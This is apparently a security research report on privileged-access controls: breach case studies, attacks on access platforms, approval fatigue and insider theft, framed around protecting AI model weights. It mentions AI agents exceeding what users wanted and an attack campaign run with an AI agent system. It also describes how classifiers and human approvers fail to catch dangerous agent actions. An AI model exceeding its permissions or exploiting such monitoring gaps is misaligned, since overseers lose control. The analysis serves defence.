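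The regulator fined LastPass for letting senior employees open their work vaults from personal devices and link their work and personal vaults so that one master password opened both. It did not fine the company for having standing privilege. LastPass allowed only company laptops to connect remotely to its internal network, but the vault with the keys was available over the internet. Requiring a company device for the vault might have prevented the theft without any change to the engineers' rights.

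### Stryker's device-management console

On March 11, 2026, an attack on Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, disrupted its ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Stryker said in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that the attack affected its internal Microsoft systems but not its medical products. It also said that some patients' procedures had to be rescheduled because shipments of personalized implants were delayed.

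The attackers apparently used Intune, Microsoft's service for managing a company's computers and phones, which lets administrators remotely erase a device, such as a lost laptop. According to TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*, an anonymous source told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers took over an Intune administrator's account, used it to create a new Global Administrator account and erased almost 80,000 devices. SOCRadar, a security company, gives the reported time as 5 to 8 a.m. UTC and cautions that Stryker has not confirmed this sequence.

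Some of it has independent support. Researchers at the security firm Halcyon said such an attack would need Intune or Global Administrator rights, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. The group that claimed responsibility, Handala, said it had erased over 200,000 systems and stolen 50 terabytes of data, but TechRadar reports that investigators found no evidence of stolen data. Stryker first said it had found no malware, but corrected this on March 23, saying the attackers had used a malicious file to hide their activity. The company has not said how or when the attackers first got in, so the time before detection is unknown. It also has not said whether the administrator's rights were permanent.

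Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attack had a material effect on Stryker's first-quarter earnings. Adjusted earnings per share fell 8.5% from a year earlier, according to Medical Device Network, but the company also blamed tariffs and interest costs.

If the reported figures are right, the attackers erased about 27,000 devices an hour. A two-hour grant of the administrator's role would have given them time to erase about 53,000, so expiry would have helped only if it had kept them from getting the role at all. If activating the role didn't require a colleague's approval, an attacker who controlled the administrator's account and could pass the login checks might have activated it.

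Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage much more. Few administrators need to erase tens of thousands of devices in a morning. If each could erase only twenty a day, or only those in one office, the attackers could not have caused a global shutdown, though they could still have been a nuisance. The quota would also have to apply to new accounts, and administrators would have to be unable to change it.

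A week after the attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) issued an alert, with contributions from Microsoft and Stryker, urging organisations to require a second administrator's approval for high-impact actions such as erasing devices. Microsoft also advised customers to list their broad, standing Intune roles and replace them with narrower ones, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*.

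The second approval could fail if the attackers did create a Global Administrator account, because they might request the erasure from one account and approve it from another. CISA also recommends requiring approval for changes to Intune's administrative roles, which closes part of this gap. But Global Administrator is a role in Entra, Microsoft's separate login service, so a company should also protect the creation of administrators there. At a minimum, new accounts should not be able to approve anything for several days.

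### Rights that belong to software

JIT elevation for people has no effect on an application that uses its own credentials. In October 2026, attackers exploited application access of this kind through ConnectWise, which supplies software to companies that manage other companies' computers. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the campaign to a group the company calls Storm-0940. Microsoft says the group used an AI agent system, ARTEX, to speed up the attack, which let it abuse application credentials across customers' Microsoft 365 environments.

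ConnectWise suspended its Cloud Backup service, according to *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users* (Jones, 2026). Companies that manage other firms' systems said the attacker had used compromised credentials to reach customers' environments.

Software is hard to fit into an approval system. A backup service, for example, may need to read every mailbox and file each night, when nobody is available to approve a request. A customer could have no employees with standing privilege and still have given this permission to the backup supplier. An attacker who steals the service's credential can then use that permission without anyone's approval.

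The customer can still reduce the risk by letting the application read files but not change them, accepting its credential only from the supplier's known network addresses, or capping how much it can read in an hour. The supplier could also replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire within minutes. None of these measures would be a complete defence if the attacker controlled the supplier's servers, because the servers would keep obtaining fresh credentials and using them from the expected addresses. Read-only access would also not prevent copying.

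The Midnight Blizzard intrusion, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, may involve both kinds of right. Bistolfi and colleagues report that the attackers entered through an old test account. Expiry could have removed that account's rights if the scheme had covered test accounts, but it would not have removed the rights of any application the account could control. Microsoft's later programme to reduce its applications' privileges addresses those application rights.

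### Which control would have mattered

The table gives a judgment on each case. "Expiry" means that a person must activate a right before using it but does not need a colleague's approval. The judgments assume that the published accounts are correct and that the attackers would not have changed their methods.

| Breach | Right the attacker used | Expiry | Second approver | Narrower rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
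| Twitter, 2020 | Employees' access to support tools | Little effect | Probably, for the most sensitive accounts | Probably, if tied to a user's request |
| Uber, 2022: employees' accounts | Elevated permissions in internal tools | Perhaps | Perhaps | Would have reduced the damage |
| Uber, 2022: scripts, as KPMG describes them | Administrators' stored credentials | No | No | Would have reduced the damage |
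| LastPass, 2022 | An engineer's keys to the backups | Perhaps, if the AWS key also expired | Probably | Probably, if no one person had all the keys |
| Microsoft, disclosed in 2024 | An old test account's accumulated rights | Only if the scheme covered test accounts | Only if the scheme covered test accounts | Probably |
| Stryker, 2026, as reported | An administrator's power to erase devices | Little effect | Probably, unless the attacker could create the approver | Would have greatly reduced the damage |
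| ConnectWise, 2026 | An application's credentials | No, for people's grants | No | Might have reduced the damage |

Expiry does worst partly because two of the attacks were fast. Twitter's attackers needed less than a day and Stryker's reportedly needed three hours, whereas the LastPass thief copied data for five weeks. The approver column may overstate how much approval would have helped. Twitter's attackers moved on to other employees when the first ones lacked the right access, and attackers facing an approval rule would presumably have targeted the approvers.

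### Why breach statistics do not measure the effect

Annual breach studies cover far more incidents, but they don't measure the role of permanent administrative rights. The Verizon figure that the Cloud Security Alliance cites, for example, counts breaches that involve misused credentials. Under a broad definition, almost every row in the table would count, including the two in which temporary grants for employees would have made no difference. Measuring the role of permanent administrative rights would require a study that separates ordinary accounts, administrators' accounts and application credentials, and records whether each right was permanent.

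Even that study would be insufficient if it covered only breached companies. Suppose that 1,800 companies have standing privilege and 200 have removed it, and that 5% of each group suffers a serious breach in a year. The first group has 90 breaches and the second has 10, so standing privilege was present in 90% of the breaches even though removing it had no effect. Now suppose that removing it halves the risk. The second group then has five breaches, and the share rises only to about 95%. Nobody could tell these two situations apart without knowing how many companies in each group escaped a breach.

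A better study would compare breach rates at companies that have removed standing privilege with rates at companies that haven't. But companies that remove it probably also spend more on security, so a lower rate might have another cause. Random assignment would solve this problem, but serious breaches are too rare for a small trial. If the yearly rate were 5% with standing privilege and 2.5% without it, researchers would need about 900 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year at the usual 5% significance level.

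A more practical experiment would measure how often a stolen employee account leads to administrative rights, using real thefts or hired testers. A large company could move its teams to temporary access in random order and compare the teams that have moved with those still waiting. If intruders gained administrative rights in 30% of cases with standing privilege and 10% without it, about 60 stolen accounts in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

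The company would have to include attempts that failed. Thefts that nobody discovered would still be missing, so tests with known starting points would be more reliable for this comparison. The researchers should also record whether the intruder reached the protected data by any route. Otherwise, a company might claim success because thieves stopped getting administrators' rights, even if they had started using passwords stored in scripts instead.

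## Attacks on privileged access management platforms

An attacker who can't steal an administrator's account may instead attack the PAM platform, which permanently holds, or can create, the rights the company took from its staff. If the forty engineers at Ruth's company gave up their permanent access to checkpoints, the platform that issues their two-hour grants could still open every checkpoint at any hour.

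### Where a platform can fail

A platform's stored secrets include the passwords in its vault and the keys it uses to sign certificates or log in to cloud services. An attacker who copies them can use them elsewhere until someone changes them, and the platform may have no record of that use.

The policy engine determines who may have which rights. An attacker who can feed it false information or edit its rules doesn't need to steal a password, because the platform will issue a valid grant, which may look normal afterwards. If an approval is only an entry in the platform's database, someone who controls the database can add a false one.

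The remote-session component connects people to the machines they work on. An attacker who controls it may be able to reach those machines and interfere with approved users' open sessions. The component often has to accept connections from outside the company, which makes it hard to hide.

Many customers also let the vendor run the platform in the vendor's cloud. The vendor's systems then have some control over each customer's access system, so one theft at the vendor can affect many customers.

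### The Treasury intrusion

BeyondTrust sells PAM software and a product called Remote Support, which lets technicians view and control other people's computers over the internet. In 2024, attackers got into the US Treasury through the version of Remote Support that BeyondTrust runs in its cloud. The case therefore concerns a vendor-hosted tool for remote sessions, not a system that grants temporary privileges.

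The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) quotes BeyondTrust's finding that the attackers first exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's application to reach a system in one of BeyondTrust's AWS accounts. There they obtained an API key, a secret that lets one program send commands to another. The key worked in a separate AWS account that ran Remote Support, and the attackers used it to reset passwords in customers' copies of the product. They could then presumably log in as a customer's own technicians without tricking anyone or asking for approval.

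BeyondTrust noticed unusual activity at one customer on December 2, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Three days later, it found that the attack had affected several customers, and it revoked the key and suspended their services. It told the Treasury on December 8. The US Justice Department's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025) dates the Treasury hack to between about September and December, so the attackers may have been active long before BeyondTrust noticed them. The department alleges that Yin Kecheng, a Chinese hacker, took part. No court has tested this claim, but the Treasury has imposed sanctions on him.

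BeyondTrust eventually counted 17 affected customers. The US Treasury Department (2024) told two senators in a letter that the attackers had overridden the service's security, connected to employees' workstations and read unclassified documents. Engadget's later report, *China-linked hackers accessed over 400 US Treasury computers, including Janet Yellen's*, says the attackers took about 50 files from the computer of Yellen, then Treasury secretary. It calls those files classified, which conflicts with the Treasury's letter. The attackers also reached the offices that handle sanctions, according to Nextgov's *US charges 12 Chinese nationals for hacks into government systems* (2025).

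It is unclear to what extent flaws in BeyondTrust's own software contributed to the attack. The company found two during its investigation. *BeyondTrust Remote Support SaaS Service Security Investigation* (Cashin, 2024) announced on December 16 that the company had updated its cloud customers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attackers exploited both flaws, but BeyondTrust's account of how they got the key mentions only the other company's application. Both accounts could be true if the attackers used different flaws at different stages.

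Removing standing privilege from the Treasury's own administrators would probably have made little difference, since the attackers didn't need their accounts. They used a powerful API key that belonged to the vendor, BeyondTrust. The key would have been harder for them to use if it had worked only from BeyondTrust's usual machines. Customers could also have benefited from a rule, similar to Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, that the vendor can't reset a password without their approval. The rule would have to apply to BeyondTrust's software as well as its staff, because the attackers used a program's key.

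### Flaws in two widely used vaults

HashiCorp Vault and CyberArk Conjur store passwords and keys for programs as well as people. In 2025, Cyata, an identity security company, announced that it had found nine flaws in Vault and five in Conjur. It had reported them privately so that the makers could issue fixes first.

Many of the flaws weakened login checks. Some let an attacker keep guessing passwords after the system should have locked the account, or bypass a second login factor. Others let an attacker impersonate a program entitled to a secret, or gain Vault's unrestricted "root" powers. The most dangerous let attackers run their own code on the server, which Cyata says could lead to a complete takeover, in some cases without any valid login.

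Computer Weekly reports that Cyata attributed the Vault flaws entirely to errors in the software's logic. Strong encryption does little against such errors, because the vault itself decrypts the secret and gives it to the wrong person.

Cyata calls all 14 flaws "high-severity", but only six on its own list score 7 or more out of 10, the threshold for "high" on the standard severity scale. The individual scores may slightly understate the danger, since an attacker can combine several lesser flaws. Cyata sells security products and has an interest in making vaults look risky, but the vaults' makers confirmed the flaws by issuing fixes.

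Cyata reported the Conjur flaws on May 23, and CyberArk publicly announced patches on July 15, 53 days later. SecurityWeek says CyberArk had already told its customers and knew of no attacks that used the flaws. In Vault, the flaw that allowed attackers to run code had apparently been exploitable for most of the product's ten years, according to Computer Weekly. Customers can therefore be vulnerable for much longer than the time between a report and a patch. Earlier attacks are also hard to rule out, because someone who takes over a vault may be able to tamper with its logs.

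### The flaw that attackers exploited in 2026

On January 31, 2026, researchers at Hacktron AI found another serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software, according to The Hacker News (2026). It affected Remote Support and older versions of Privileged Remote Access, and it let an attacker run commands on the server without logging in. The researchers used AI to look for variants of known flaws, according to the security company Rapid7, and attackers can do the same.

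BeyondTrust fixed the flaw for its cloud customers by February 2 and published a notice on February 6 (BeyondTrust, 2026). Customers who ran the software on their own servers had to install the patch themselves unless they had turned on automatic updates, and those with very old versions had to upgrade first. On February 13, CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, investigated several break-ins that exploited the flaw in BeyondTrust's software. An attacker who exploited it effectively controlled the server's settings, the sessions it managed and its network traffic, though without root access. Attackers stole data, including a full copy of a database, and created new administrator accounts elsewhere on the victims' networks. Patching the software would not remove those accounts.

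Unit 42 found victims in finance, law, technology, universities, retail and health care, across five countries, but did not name or count them. CISA acknowledged related attacks that led to ransomware, according to RH-ISAC's *VShell and SparkRAT Observed in Exploitation of BeyondTrust Critical Vulnerability (CVE-2026-1731)*. Unit 42 counted more than 16,400 vulnerable systems on the internet, whereas Hacktron AI estimated that about 8,500 might be vulnerable.

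SecurityBrief reports that the security company Arctic Wolf saw attacks only on systems that customers ran themselves, but in 2024 the attackers went through BeyondTrust's cloud. Customers that let the vendor run the platform may get patches within days but depend on the vendor to protect its own keys. Running the platform themselves avoids that dependence, but they then have to notice and install every urgent patch.

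Unit 42 traced the 2026 flaw to the same component as the more serious of the two 2024 flaws, and concluded that earlier fixes had not fully solved the problem. A company that had promptly installed every patch could therefore still have been vulnerable. Its other defences have to work even when the platform contains an unreported flaw.

### Limiting the damage

Keeping the platform off the public internet would stop many attackers from reaching it. Unit 42 recommends placing management interfaces on a separate internal network or behind a gateway that checks users first. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability affecting BeyondTrust* (2026) advises customers who can't patch immediately to restrict who can connect or to take exposed systems off the internet. Hiding only the administrators' pages probably wouldn't have been enough in 2026, because the BeyondTrust flaw was in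 a component that accepts connections from users' devices.

A tool for helping employees with their laptops often has to be reachable from anywhere, but a system that grants access to model weights doesn't. Ruth's company should use separate platforms for the two jobs. Otherwise, a flaw in the laptop tool could expose the weights.

A hardware security module is a device that uses a key without revealing it. If it holds the key that decrypts the vault, someone who steals a backup of the vault can't read it. But an intruder who has taken over the running platform can use the device to decrypt secrets, just as the platform normally does. The device is more useful for protecting a certificate authority's signing key, because an intruder can create certificates while in control of the platform but can't copy the key and keep creating them after the company has removed their access.

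Requiring an outsider's approval for changes to the platform's rules helps less if the platform enforces the requirement itself, because an attacker who can run code on its server may be able to bypass it. Daniel could instead sign each approval with a hardware key, and a separate gateway in front of the checkpoint storage could verify his signature. An attacker who controlled the platform could still forge an approval, but the gateway would reject it. This works only if the platform's administrators can't change the gateway or replace Daniel's key.

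The company can also use rules in the cloud provider's own system to set a limit on what the platform may grant. For example, it could let the platform grant access only to one folder of checkpoints for debugging. The platform's account must not be able to raise that limit.

Cyata recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. An attacker who controls the platform can still issue new ones, but recovery is much easier. Suppose a company's vault holds 5,000 permanent passwords and each takes five minutes to change. Replacing them all would take about 417 hours. If the company used one-hour credentials instead, it could rebuild the platform, replace its signing key and wait for the old credentials to expire. It would still have to search for accounts that the attacker had created.

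Logs also need to be stored where the platform can't alter or delete them. In some of the 2026 break-ins, Unit 42 found that attackers had taken over the main administrator's account for a minute, then restored it and deleted the tool they had used. Immediately copying every log entry to separate storage would preserve some evidence of this. But an attacker who controls the platform can also send false entries, so reviewers also need records from the systems the platform gives access to, such as the log of Ruth's checkpoint storage.

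A company also has to be able to work without its platform, because the safest response to a break-in may be to turn the platform off. BeyondTrust shut down affected customers' systems in December 2024, though it gave them replacements. An attacker could also lock people out on purpose. Cyata warns that someone who controls a vault can change the credentials in it and disable people's accounts.

The emergency accounts Microsoft recommends would help only if the platform couldn't change or disable them. The company should also keep clean installation files and a list of every system the platform can reach, and store both away from the platform. At least once a year, it could disconnect the platform for an hour to see what work stops.

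### One target or many

A central access broker gives attackers a single target, and anyone who compromises it can reach everything behind it. The alternative is hundreds of permanent passwords, any of which an attacker might find. The better choice depends on what each credential gives access to.

Suppose a company has 200 systems, each with its own permanent password, and each password has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. The company has an 87% chance of losing at least one system each year, and loses two on average. Suppose instead that a central platform controls all 200 systems and has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year. The company still loses two systems a year on average, but in most years it loses none, and about once a century it loses all of them. A company that couldn't survive losing everything at once might reasonably prefer separate passwords.

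The comparison changes when many credentials give access to the same resource. Any one of the forty engineers' accounts at Ruth's company could expose the checkpoints. If each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is 33%. With temporary grants, if the company takes a week on average to discover a thief, one who stays in the account has a 43% chance of seeing a grant before then. This reduces the yearly risk to the checkpoints to about 16%, or 17% after adding a 1% chance that someone takes over the platform.

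A takeover risk of about 20% a year would cancel the platform's whole benefit. These percentages are invented, but they leave a wide margin for a platform that the company isolates and patches quickly. The risk may well have exceeded 20% for an unpatched server on the public internet in February 2026.

The objection is stronger for vendors, because a flaw in a popular platform may work against thousands of customers, while a password left in one company's script is useful only against that company. Attackers therefore have more reason to look for the flaw. But the vendor can also repair it for many customers at once, as BeyondTrust did for its cloud customers within two days, whereas each company has to find and replace its own scattered passwords.

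Installing a privileged access management platform doesn't remove the passwords scattered across a company's systems. The company may keep old ones as a precaution, and a script like those KPMG described at Uber could contain a password to the platform itself. The company then has to protect both the scattered passwords and the platform.

Ruth's company can get most of the benefit without putting everything behind one system. It could give the weights their own small broker, with different administrators and no connection to the platform used for ordinary servers. Each extra broker needs its own patches, logs and emergency accounts, so this makes sense for a few critical assets but not for every server.

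## How carefully people approve access requests: experiments and logs

If one access request in 10,000 is malicious and Daniel reviews twenty a day, he will see a malicious one about every 500 working days, or two years. He could approve everything without reading it and be right 99.99% of the time. If he spends three minutes on each request, he will work 500 hours for every malicious one he has a chance to stop. If he also wrongly refuses 1% of honest requests, he will refuse about 100 of them for each malicious one he sees.

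The rate of 1 in 10,000 is invented, but the true rate is presumably low at most companies. Approvers also get almost no feedback, because a bad approval looks like a good one until someone discovers the theft. These conditions encourage approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize requests less because they review so many and nearly all are legitimate.

No controlled study appears to have tested people who approve privileged access. The nearest evidence concerns software developers who supervise AI agents, doctors who receive drug warnings and employees who receive login prompts they didn't request.

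### What a high approval rate shows

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accept 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks turned off. Daniel can't turn off access requests, but he could ask for longer grants or automatic approval,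 which would restore some of the standing privilege his company removed.

Hospitals have studied a similar problem for longer. Their ordering systems warn doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and doctors can override the warnings. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, override rates can exceed 90%, and frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so doctors miss the warnings that matter.

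But doctors are often right to override warnings. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 warnings about drug combinations in primary care from 2009 to 2011. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of them. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 people who overrode most often, and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. The remaining 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

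Another study, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, found that only 7.3% of 382 warnings were clinically relevant. The study selected drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, so the share among all warnings may be higher. Even 7.3% is 730 times Daniel's rate of 1 in 10,000, so he gets far less practice than a doctor at recognizing a real problem. For access systems, the most useful part of the hospital studies is their method. A company could have an expert re-examine a sample of approvals and count how many were wrong, which the approval rate alone doesn't show.

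### Planted commands and unexpected prompts

Anthropic directly measured how often people miss dangerous requests in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom an outside research firm hired for a coding study. The testers knew that the firm was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. An automatic classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

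The published totals imply these combined results:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. The two therefore tended to miss the same commands, which makes a second approver less valuable.

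Anthropic had a stake in this result because it was making the classifier the default. The testers were also in a test environment, where a mistake would have few consequences for them, whereas Daniel would be guarding his own company's weights. The experiment is good evidence that people can overlook an obvious danger in a stream of routine prompts, but 13.6% is not an estimate of the share of malicious requests Daniel would catch.

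The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random, so other differences between long and short sessions may explain part of the drop. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, compares this kind of behaviour to habituation, in which people respond less to a security warning the more often they see it. Only 47.7% of its survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully.

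*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for the same decline in records of people reviewing code written by AI agents. Over time, reviewers approved more of the code and wrote 28% fewer comments on specific lines. They may have learned to trust the agents, been under pressure from a growing backlog, or stopped looking closely out of habit. The paper favours habit and argues that reviewers who had only gained trust would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly. That argument isn't conclusive, because better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The paper also concedes that some of the reduced effort may be rational.

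An approver of access requests faces the same ambiguity. After Ruth has made a hundred honest requests, Daniel, who approves them, has good reason to trust her. But someone looking for an insider to bribe would prefer Ruth for the same reason, because nobody questions her requests.

Login prompts require a simpler judgment, because anyone who isn't trying to log in should refuse. Uber's attacker got in after a contractor accepted one of a series of such prompts. Cisco Talos, a security research group, reports on 15,000 attacks between June 2023 and May 2024 in which someone with a stolen password sent prompts to the account owner's phone. Users accepted 5% of these prompts. IT Brew (2024) adds that most users who accepted had received only one to five prompts, many of them during working hours. An attacker may therefore succeed with a few prompts sent at a plausible time, without wearing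 the user down.

According to Microsoft studies cited in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022), about 1% of users accept an unexpected prompt on the first try if they only have to tap a button or enter their usual PIN. Daniel's task is harder because he expects requests from colleagues, and a thief's request can look like any other. Weinert contrasts these approvals with systems in which the user must enter a code shown on the login screen. An access system could similarly make Daniel type the name of the checkpoint he is releasing. He would then have to read at least that part of the request, though he might still not consider whether Ruth needed the checkpoint.

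### Digital escorts

Paying more attention would have done little to help many of the people who supervised Microsoft's foreign engineers on US Defense Department systems. The news organisation ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025, after it had run for almost a decade.

The US Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft relied on engineers around the world, including in China, to maintain its cloud. Indy Crowley, a Microsoft manager who negotiated with the government, told ProPublica that officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to do the work directly. He said this would have made the move to the cloud too expensive. Microsoft instead used "digital escorts", US staff with security clearances who entered commands for the engineers.

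When a system needed work, an engineer in China filed a ticket and met an escort on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the department's system with little inspection. The data there was just below the classified level and included material that directly supports military operations.

Every change required two people, but often only one of them understood it. Insight Global, a contractor that supplied escorts, advertised the job at a starting rate of $18 an hour. The advertisement's main requirement was a clearance, and it listed particular technical skills as preferred or nice to have. One of the company's escorts told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

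Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. He also said such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that the escort provided "a recording and a witness". The recording might help an investigator who understood the commands, but it wouldn't stop an attack in progress.

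The escort said the work varied so widely that nobody could learn enough to check all of it. Fatigue doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Insight Global's escorts, about 50 people, handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. That is probably fewer than twenty each, although they may have escorted engineers in other countries too.

Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems and that its practices followed government requirements. It said escorts received training in protecting data and in the specific commands they used. It also cited automated code reviews and said a US employee reviewed requests through Lockbox, the approval system its engineers use elsewhere. These checks could have caught something an escort missed, but Microsoft declined to explain how the Lockbox review worked. Insight Global said it assessed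 its escorts' technical skills and trained them.

Microsoft also said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. ProPublica obtained the security plan that the company submitted in February 2025, which says that screened staff escort "non-screened personnel". The plan doesn't mention China or foreign engineers, or that the escorts could be contractors. An official could reasonably have taken "non-screened personnel" to mean American engineers still waiting for background checks.

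Within days of the first report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the department's cloud. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to the company, an investigation and an outside audit. In September, according to ProPublica, the department changed its rules in three ways:

- Only people from "non-adversarial countries" may work on its cloud systems.
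- Escorts must be technically qualified in the code, system or technology to which they give access.
- Logs must identify both the escort and the person escorted, including their countries of origin, and must record the commands and any changed settings.

A law signed in December requires the Defense Department to bar people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to its cloud, as ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* reports. The bans remove some of the people most exposed to pressure from hostile governments, but an escort who can't read a script is no better at judging one from an engineer in a friendly country. The qualification rule addresses that weakness, but it will need independent tests of the escorts' skills, since Insight Global said it was already assessing them.

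ProPublica did not identify any attack carried out through an escort. Its *How Microsoft’s “Little Workaround” Created a Major Pentagon Threat* (July 2026) reports that the Pentagon would not say whether the Pentagon's own investigation had found anything.

### Attention, knowledge and information

A company can test whether its approvers lack attention or knowledge by giving each of them ten sample requests, telling them that one is malicious, and setting no time limit. An approver who finds it but misses similar requests in daily work probably has an attention problem. One who can't find it needs training or should hand the job to someone who knows the system.

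Even an expert may misjudge a request that leaves out necessary information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the action. For example, a prompt to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains, and even a senior engineer couldn't tell from the prompt alone what that code does.

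### Remedies and the evidence for them

Reducing the number of requests, as Google's safe proxies can do, should help if repetition dulls attention. But it probably would not make approval reliable by itself, because Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

**Risk-based automatic approval** clears safer requests automatically and sends the rest for closer checks. In the design Anthropic described in March, Claude Code could freely read files and edit those within the user's project, while a classifier checked riskier actions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

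If a filter for access requests had the same error rates, it would flag about 40 honest requests in every 10,000 and have an 83% chance of flagging the malicious one. About one in fifty flagged requests would be malicious, compared with one in 10,000 of all requests. Ruth's company makes about 1,560 requests a year, so the filter would flag about six, and an expert could spend an hour on each. But 17% of malicious requests would go through unreviewed, and an insider could learn which requests the filter lets through.

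The company would also have to rank the risks differently. Anthropic puts reading files in its safest category, but a person should review every request to read a full checkpoint, whatever the filter decides. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

**Reviewing commands instead of reasons** makes it harder for the requester to talk the approver into a bad decision. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's request and the agent's next action, but not the agent's explanation. It performed worse when Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool output. When Anthropic gave it only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked some that users had plainly requested.

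If people respond in the same way, Daniel should see Ruth's exact command beside a description of the task from someone else, such as the engineer who reported the fault, and rely less on her own justification. He also has to check that the task requires the command. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

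A command's text can hide its effects, so the system should also show which files the command would read and how much data it would move. People may engage more with requests that describe what would be done. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval and 3% of individual permission prompts, but they may reject a plan because they want different work done, not because they have noticed a danger.

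**Randomly assigned approvers** may not understand the request unless they are also experts, so the pool for checkpoint access should include only people who know how researchers use checkpoints. The case for assigning experts at random rests on the odds of collusion and the escorts' experience. No published trial seems to have compared it with letting requesters choose their approvers.

**Test requests** are fake malicious requests that a company sends to its approvers, much as Anthropic's research firm planted dangerous commands. Approving one must never grant real access. If each of the company's twenty approvers received three a year, someone who approved everything would miss all three every year, while someone who misses 10% of bad requests would miss all three only once in a thousand years on average. The company could then identify its most careless approvers even if its average error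 rate is low.

The tests might also make approvers more careful by giving them something to find, but Anthropic's experiment didn't examine this. They could backfire if approvers began to dismiss strange requests as tests. An insider caught making a dishonest request might claim it was a test, so the company should record each test in advance, where approvers and requesters can't see or alter the record.

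**Approval times and refusal rates** are simple to collect but easy to misread. *Habituation at the Gate* found that reviewers took longer to respond as their approval rates rose, and explains this by code waiting longer in a queue while people spent less time reading it. An access system should therefore measure the time from when the approver opens a request, not from when the requester submits it. An approver who accepts a page of commands after two seconds can't have read it, but a two-minute delay may only mean that they left the window open.

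A refusal rate near zero is normal when almost every request is honest. The company would learn more by counting how often Daniel asks a question, shortens a grant or narrows it to fewer files, because many people honestly ask for more access than their work needs. If he does none of these in several hundred requests, a second person should review a sample of his approvals.

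## Court cases and inquiries: insiders who already had access

Even an attentive approver can approve a thief's request, because insiders often have a legitimate reason to request access. An engineer who stole trade secrets about Google's AI data centers worked on the software that ran those data centers. At Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, criminals bribed support agents who opened customers' records as part of their jobs. If these employees had needed to request access, most of their requests would have looked ordinary.

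### Linwei Ding and Google's design documents

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his work entitled him to read confidential information about the hardware and software of Google's AI data centers. A jury later convicted him of stealing trade secrets, but the verdict doesn't confirm every detail in the indictment.

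Prosecutors alleged that Ding copied files from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023. He pasted the contents of internal documents into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. According to the indictment, this helped him evade immediate detection. Less than a month after the first upload, a Chinese startup emailed him about becoming its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock.

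Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that, after the trial, the government put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. That is about 25 documents a week. If each page was 100 kilobytes, he uploaded about four megabytes a day, and the total was less than a five-hundredth the size of Ruth's one-terabyte checkpoint. A limit on outgoing data strict enough to protect weights would probably not have stopped him.

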